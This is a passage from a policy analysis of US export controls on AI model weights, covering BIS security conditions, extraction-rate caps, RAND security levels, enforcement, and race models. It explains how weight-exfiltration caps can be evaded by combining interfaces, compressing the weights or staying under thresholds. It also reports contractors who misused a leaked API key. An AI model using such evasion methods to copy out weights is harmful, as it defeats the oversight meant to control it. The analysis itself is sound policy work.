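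An imitator with a copy of the weights would avoid most of this work and would also get the skills that nobody had thought to sample. Weight controls therefore still matter against a government that wants the newest model immediately and has no developer able to build one. They do much less against Chinese companies that already have large clusters and can train their own models on the controlled model's answers. Once one of those companies publishes its model, such a government can download that instead.

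## Theft, security and enforcement

A government that cannot build or imitate the newest closed model may try to steal it. In its 2025 rule, BIS tried to guard against this by attaching security conditions to controlled weights stored abroad. BIS wrote in the preamble that some risk of theft or diversion would remain even if an approved company held the weights in an allied country with strong export controls.

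### What a site abroad had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement 10 to part 748 of the EAR, which it wrote mainly for approved data centres. License Exception AIA applied the same paragraphs to any other foreign site that received controlled weights without a licence.

Paragraph 14 covers the data centre as a whole. The operator had to follow NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, in a way consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP High includes about 400 controls on matters such as passwords, encryption, backups and the response to security breaches. BIS added nine more, one of which required testers to try to get into the building. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. An outside assessor had to certify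 compliance every year.

In paragraph 14, BIS asked for security "consistent with" the FedRAMP High requirements, not for FedRAMP approval. That wording may answer Glueck's objection that no foreign site could meet FedRAMP High, since the operator of a site in Frankfurt could argue that the same locks, logs and encryption as a site in Virginia were enough.

Paragraph 15 contains the conditions specific to weights. The operator had to store them on devices that no other organisation used. On a shared cloud server, a flaw in the software that separates customers can let one read another's data. The operator also had to keep logs of use, follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, and limit how fast data could leave.

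Under paragraph 18, the operator had to plan how to vet everyone with access to the site or its systems, and run a programme to detect disloyal staff. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra checks. These limits depended on past employers, not nationality. A Chinese engineer who had only worked for Google could get unescorted access, while a Cypriot who had done compulsory military service might not, because Cyprus is on the arms-embargo list. The exclusions applied to people entering the data centre, but it was unclear whether they covered engineers who managed its servers from elsewhere, even though someone could steal a file without entering the building.

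Because these three paragraphs had a later deadline than the rest of the rule, companies could apparently have used the licence exception for eight months to send weights to sites that did not yet comply. The rule was rescinded before that deadline, so no company had to meet the conditions and nobody knows how well they would have worked.

### The six-month extraction test

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and a large file takes a long time to move over a slow connection. In paragraph 15, BIS therefore required the operator to review every interface through which anyone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, work out how much data each one needed to send for its legitimate purpose, and monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow,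 reviewed API, such as one that only answers prompts or only runs fine-tuning jobs.

Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a one-terabyte model the dividing line is

10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second,

or 63 kilobytes a second. For the introduction's two-terabyte model it would be about 127.

A data centre's ordinary connections are far faster. A ten-gigabit connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, about 20,000 times as much.

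At four bytes per token, 63 kilobytes of text a second is almost 16,000 tokens a second, enough to answer about 300 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. Any popular chatbot sends more than that in total, so its operator would have needed a narrow API, which such services already use. The test would have mattered more for engineers' tools, such as remote logins, backup systems and shared drives, because an engineer could no longer have used them to copy a whole model to another machine overnight.

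BIS applied the test to each interface separately and did not limit their combined output. Ten interfaces that each sent 50 kilobytes a second would all pass, but an intruder who used all ten could take the terabyte in 23 days. BIS also did not specify how to measure the size of the weights. Many models still work well when compressed to a quarter of their original size, and an intruder who compressed the weights first could get them out through a single interface at 63 kilobytes a second in about six and a half weeks. The operator had to monitor the flow and might notice either attempt, but transfers under the caps would look much like normal traffic.

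Slowing a thief down is still useful because stolen weights lose their value quickly. Open models are three to six months behind closed ones, so a thief who needed half a year to extract a model might end up with one no better than those anyone can download for free.

### How strong an attacker the conditions would stop

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a five-level scale for judging the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers a developer should probably be able to stop and roughly how much they can spend on one operation.

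| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
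| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

BIS did not tie its conditions to this scale, but they seem closest to level 3. The US government wrote FedRAMP High for unclassified data, not for secrets that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to obtain. The rate limits and dedicated devices go further than FedRAMP High, and a careful operator might have got part of the way to level 4. But a site that serves customers over the internet can't use one of the most effective defences against a state, which is disconnecting from outside networks.

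BIS wrote the rule mainly to keep advanced models away from China and the other arms-embargoed countries. China's intelligence services belong in the last two rows of the table, and they would have good reason to spend heavily on theft. A government could spend the whole level 5 budget on stealing one model, and that would be half the $2 billion cost of the training cluster in the earlier example.

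Even intelligence agencies struggle to keep such attackers out. In December 2026, US officials suspected China-linked hackers of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets them target several organisations.

### What the leading developers claim

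When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced new protections for the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. BIS's caps use the same idea. Anthropic did not claim that these protections would stop a determined state. In its August 2026 risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

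Outside assessments are no more encouraging. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that these assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic's own risk report supports the more important conclusion that its defences could not reliably keep out a capable state.

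Both companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they had recruited people from American intelligence. The larger changes would slow them down. Rosen's list included isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information, all of which would make it harder for researchers to work with a model. A company that made these changes alone would risk falling behind.

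A less sophisticated incident suggests how hard it is to monitor insiders. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use its models for unassigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that this access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors took no weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse by closing their access.

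Stolen weights come without the provider's filters. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so a thief who copied the model Anthropic sells to the public would also have the one it reserves for selected defenders.

### The copies in the United States

BIS's security conditions covered foreign sites and approved data centres but not a developer's own sites in the United States, the gap that Heim had pointed out. For example, a former Chinese government employee could not have had unescorted access to a compliant data centre in Malaysia, but could have worked directly with the weights in San Francisco as a permanent employee of an American developer. The licence requirement exempted such employees, and paragraph 18 did not apply to the developer's office.

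Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Export law is poorly suited to imposing such a requirement because it applies when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign national. A domestic security standard would protect the original weights as well as the foreign copies. Rosen also wanted the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, since a private company can't easily learn what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

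### How BIS would find out

BIS has a staff in the hundreds, and Congress gave it $191 million for 2024. At Heim's minimum price of $20,000 each, that would buy fewer than 10,000 leading AI chips. The money has to cover administering and enforcing controls on items from machine tools to encryption software, worldwide.

Chips are easier to track than weights because they have serial numbers and are shipped through freight companies and customs. Under the 2025 rule, a company seeking approval for a data centre in a single country had to explain how it could verify that its chips were still there. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives the example of "ping times" to nearby secure servers, which measure how long a signal takes to reach a computer and return. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that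 responds within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This method can't detect the theft of weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

Twice a year, approved operators had to tell BIS how many chips they had at each site, but not how many copies of controlled weights. They also had to tell BIS if they stopped meeting any of the conditions. BIS did not extend that duty, set out in paragraph 11, to the other sites that could receive weights under License Exception AIA. For those sites, it could ask for the exporter's records and the yearly security certificate. BIS would therefore have learned of an illegal transfer mainly from an honest company, a whistleblower or an intelligence agency.

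Chip smuggling cases show that large quantities of heavy, traceable hardware can get past BIS, so the agency has little chance of spotting a two-terabyte file among a cloud company's normal traffic. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 and weighs 130 kilograms, the alleged $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek involved about 1,300 servers weighing about 170 tonnes in total.

### Developers outside the United States

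BIS would have had even less information about models trained abroad. Gibson Dunn expected few closed models worldwide to fall outside the foreign direct product rule for weights, but it doubted that all foreign developers would know of the US claim of jurisdiction or accept it.

Suppose an Emirati developer sends controlled weights from Abu Dhabi to a customer in São Paulo without a licence. Both companies are outside the United States, the file need not pass through it, and neither country's police enforce American export law. If BIS finds out, its most effective penalty is to refuse the developer more chips. This could deter a company that plans to buy thousands of them next year, but it is much less of a threat to a Chinese developer that BIS already denies the best chips. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights anyway. BIS would have had most influence over companies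 in friendly countries, which were the least likely to give a model to an adversary.

### The few companies that matter

Supporters of the weight control can reply that BIS did not need to watch everyone. In the preamble, BIS said it aimed to address only the starkest risks at the frontier and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. Few companies can afford to train a model above 10^26 operations, and those that can have lawyers, well-known addresses and a constant need for new chips. If an approved operator broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its approval worldwide and deny it chips or export licences, which would hurt a company racing its competitors more than most fines would.

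The June 2026 order supports this reply. Anthropic complied within hours with a letter it disputed, so it would very probably have followed a published standard for storing weights. Smugglers behave differently, but they deal in chips because chips are for sale. Nobody sells the weights of the best closed models, so a thief has to get them from one of the companies that BIS can regulate.

That makes the security conditions the most enforceable part of the weight control, at least for American companies. But a company could have met every condition and still had its weights stolen by a state. Raising a careless foreign site from security level 2 to level 3 would keep out attackers with up to $1 million to spend, including many criminal groups, but not reliably China's intelligence services.

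## Whether delay lowers the danger in a race

Stealing weights is only one way for a rival to get a dangerous capability, and the rival will use whichever way works first. An export control on weights can therefore delay the rival only until the next-quickest way works.

### How many months a control adds

Suppose an American developer finishes a model with a dangerous capability, and count the months from that day. A foreign rival could lawfully receive the weights in month 1, download an equally capable open model in month 3, steal the weights in month 8, or finish training its own model in month 10, with distilled answers to help. Without a control, the rival has the capability in month

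min(1, 3, 8, 10) = 1.

If BIS refuses a licence, only the first date no longer applies. The rival then gets the capability in month min(3, 8, 10) = 3, a delay of two months. If the developer would never have sent the weights anyway, the control causes no delay, because the rival gets the capability in month 3 either way.

The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Month without the control | Month with it | Months gained |
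|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The developer would never have sent the weights | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The open model takes 7 months, about the measured lag for hacking | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Nobody publishes an equal model | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Nobody publishes an equal model, and better security delays theft to month 14 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Most developers want to keep their weights secret, so the second row is the usual case. If there was a 10% chance that the developer would have sent this rival the weights, the expected gain in the original example is 0.2 months, or about six days.

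Storage conditions can help even when nobody is willing to supply the rival. Suppose the developer runs its own copy at a poorly guarded foreign site, where the rival could steal it in month 2. If the conditions delay the theft to month 8, the rival must wait until the open model comes out in month 3, a delay of one month. Without an open model, the delay is six months. Storage conditions are also the only part of an export control on weights that could do much against terrorists, since no American developer would knowingly send them a model.

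A rule that delays a rival by two months on every model still leaves the rival two months behind after ten years, because the delays do not accumulate from one model to the next.

### What defenders can do with the time

A short delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), called the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power and water companies prepare for new kinds of attack, build defensive tools with the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment.

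According to Toner, governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting the capability earlier. If testers in the example see the capability coming four months before the developer finishes the model, defenders gain twice as much time as the control would give them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar argument a year earlier. It warned that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. It proposed adaptation as a complement to controls. Lennart Heim, a co-author, later analysed the 2025 rule for RAND.

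The best evidence of how defenders use a head start comes from Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's late-May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

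In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published a similar open model within four months.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, made much slower progress. By late May, they had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic noted that most of the reports were recent and said it expected many more fixes soon.

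Few fixes had appeared in Anthropic's public records by the autumn. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger in September, against 2,096 reports that projects had received but not confirmed as fixed. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings in that time. At that pace, projects would need more than 20 years to clear the September backlog.

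The true number of fixes is probably higher. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 in September, and the company updates the ledger only occasionally. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. Repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products do not appear in the ledger. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws.

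Some of the findings mattered less than Anthropic's totals suggest. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to check its claims.

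Firefox and the volunteer projects had similar warning but very different staffing. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer who handles one at a time could fix four during the two months in the example. Paying a second maintainer would double that and would keep helping after the open model came out. Writing about the June 2026 order in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, accepted that an export control can provide "friction and time" but thought the scarce resource was the capacity to sort and patch flaws.

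The Firefox result shows that a better model finds more flaws, but even this result does not show how much the delay itself helped. Mozilla might have fixed the same 271 flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, although attackers could then have found and used some of them first. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier targets.

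AI can quickly turn a published fix into an attack, so a head start protects a hospital only if the hospital installs the update soon after release. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy has called for faster fixes and releases for this reason, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Toner objects to long-term controls mainly because of the same falling cost that Sytsma modelled for RAND. She wrote that a task needing a world-class computing cluster will often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

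A simple formula shows what this does to a control. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, and a control multiplies the cost by *k*, the control delays a buyer with a fixed budget by

ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, a control that doubles it adds a delay of about seven and a half months, and one that raises it tenfold adds a little over two years.

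Toner compared the situation to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argued that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

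This argument applies to misuse that needs only a fixed level of capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Toner did not extend it to the race for the most advanced systems, whose cost keeps rising, or to the danger of people losing control of such a system. She thought chip controls could realistically limit how many organisations compete in that race. She also warned that if AI advances very quickly, the buffers may be too short to prevent a catastrophe.

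### What a longer lead does in models of a race

Delay could also reduce the danger by giving the leading developer time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level.

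When the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level of

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Here Δ is the winner's lead over the second team. The *enmity*, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If a control widens the lead to 0.4, the risk falls to 20 percent. But if the control also angers the rival's government and enmity on both sides rises to 0.8, the risk is 50 percent, higher than the 40 percent without the control.

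More teams also make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 80 percent with four. A control that pushes other countries to start their own projects could therefore raise the risk. However, in the model each new team is as likely to lead as the existing ones, whereas a national programme that starts years behind would seldom affect the gap between the top two.

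Later models add conditions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country is not very capable, so keeping it behind would postpone the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

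How long could a leader afford to pause? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, or knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn. A follower six months behind therefore needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs is

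*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.9 and *δ* about 0.13. Halving diffusion halves both numbers and lengthens the catch-up time to about 16 months. With no diffusion at all, it would be more than 29.

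This is the strongest theoretical case for controls that limit what followers learn, but a weight control would achieve only a small part of the effect, because papers, distilled answers, open models and engineers who change jobs would still spread knowledge. Gan also took the figures for the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not measure them.

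The model does not include theft, the risk of which would make security especially important to a cautious leader. A follower that steals a paused leader's weights closes the whole gap in a day, whereas if the leader had kept racing, the stolen weights would soon have been out of date.

A pause also becomes harder to maintain as the follower acquires more chips. In Gan's full calculation, where computing power keeps growing, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Chip controls could slow that decline, but weight controls would not affect it.

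The leader also has to use the time well. Another of Gan's papers, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calculates how much an extra month reduces the risk of catastrophe. Slower development reduces the risk because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, each extra month only prolongs the danger from existing models, so delay increases the risk.

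Not all supporters of controls want the leader to spend the time gained on safety. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, listed as one benefit of export controls that they let the United States deploy its AI faster than China can (FDD (2025)). Anthropic used its lead with Mythos Preview more cautiously, waiting about two months before offering a model of that class to the public. But Anthropic chose to wait, so the case does not show that a control would make a leader careful.

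Competition inside the United States limits how far an export control could encourage caution. The leading American companies are usually closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, and export law does not slow domestic competitors. In Gan's second model, three competing companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 percent. These percentages depend on assumed inputs, but it is plausible that companies move this fast because each gains from arriving first and bears only part of the risk it creates.

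In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord does not limit their speed, so Gan concluded that it would not slow the race. Gan's model also supports an argument against secrecy. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledged that the model leaves out publication delays and the foreign rivals who would also see the findings.

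Economists disagree about whether competitors would ever slow down without a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn profits until a disaster occurs. They race if the risk is low. If it is high enough, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for safety research or its competitor to catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be.

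Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they release a product. A company can keep its weights secure and still be open about its progress by letting inspectors test a model without giving them a copy. But a government that keeps every detail of its leading models secret gives its rivals a reason to assume the worst about its progress.

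A leader can also offer something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*'s model, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. This can work only if the leader has kept something the other country wants, so controls and cooperation can be compatible.

### Whether controls push others to build their own

Nobody has observed how a weight control affects the race, because BIS never enforced the one it wrote. The available evidence comes from chip controls and the June 2026 order.

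Critics of chip controls often point to DeepSeek. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but Chinese developers have adapted by using more efficient methods. An article from the Brookings Institution, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), suggested that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers had to learn to get more out of limited computing power.

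The timing fits this claim but does not prove it. Every developer saves money by using less computation, and American companies have also improved their methods. To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know what DeepSeek would have done with as many chips as it wanted. It might have found the same methods later, or found them just as early and used them to train a much larger model.

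The same problem arises with Chinese chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which warned that Chinese companies would respond to the controls by designing American parts out of their products. But the Chinese government had made replacing foreign chips a national goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015, seven years before BIS restricted advanced AI chips. The controls can't have started that effort, but they probably strengthened it, since Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia's best chips could no longer buy them and had to look for Chinese alternatives.

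China may want substitutes for American chips but not have enough of them. In early 2025, very few known models had used Huawei chips. When American companies argued that China would supply the United Arab Emirates if they did not, Toner told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this was "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China could make. That answer may not hold for long if Chinese production grows, so it is better evidence for a temporary advantage than for a permanent one.

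Export controls on model weights give foreigners less reason to build their own models than chip controls give them to build their own chips, as long as they can still use the models through an API. The June 2026 order also removed API access.

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argued that the order had demonstrated a dependence on American AI that had previously been theoretical, and that access to the best models was becoming part of national cyber defence. CEPA drew a similar lesson for allied governments, and Tech Policy Press warned that allies might develop alternatives if American policy seemed protectionist or unpredictable.

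However, many national AI programmes are older than these controls. India approved its national AI mission in March 2024, ten months before BIS published the weight control. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025, less than four weeks after the rule came out, and must have begun planning it earlier. Governments also want their own AI for jobs, their languages and control over their data. The June order may have brought these programmes more money and political support, but a plan announced after the order did not necessarily result from it.

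Few of the programmes are likely to produce a serious competitor to the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski reported that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run them. At that rate, if a country budgets for today's best model and takes two years to build it, the leaders will be spending 4 to 12 times as much by the time it is finished.

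For most countries, Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommended more modest forms of independence. A government can negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models, run models on its own hardware, keep an open-weight model as a backup, and share larger projects with its neighbours. None of this requires joining the race for the most advanced AI.

Export controls would affect the race mainly through the models that foreign customers use as a backup, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If enough of these customers pay Chinese companies to host or adapt those models, they will help fund the next ones.
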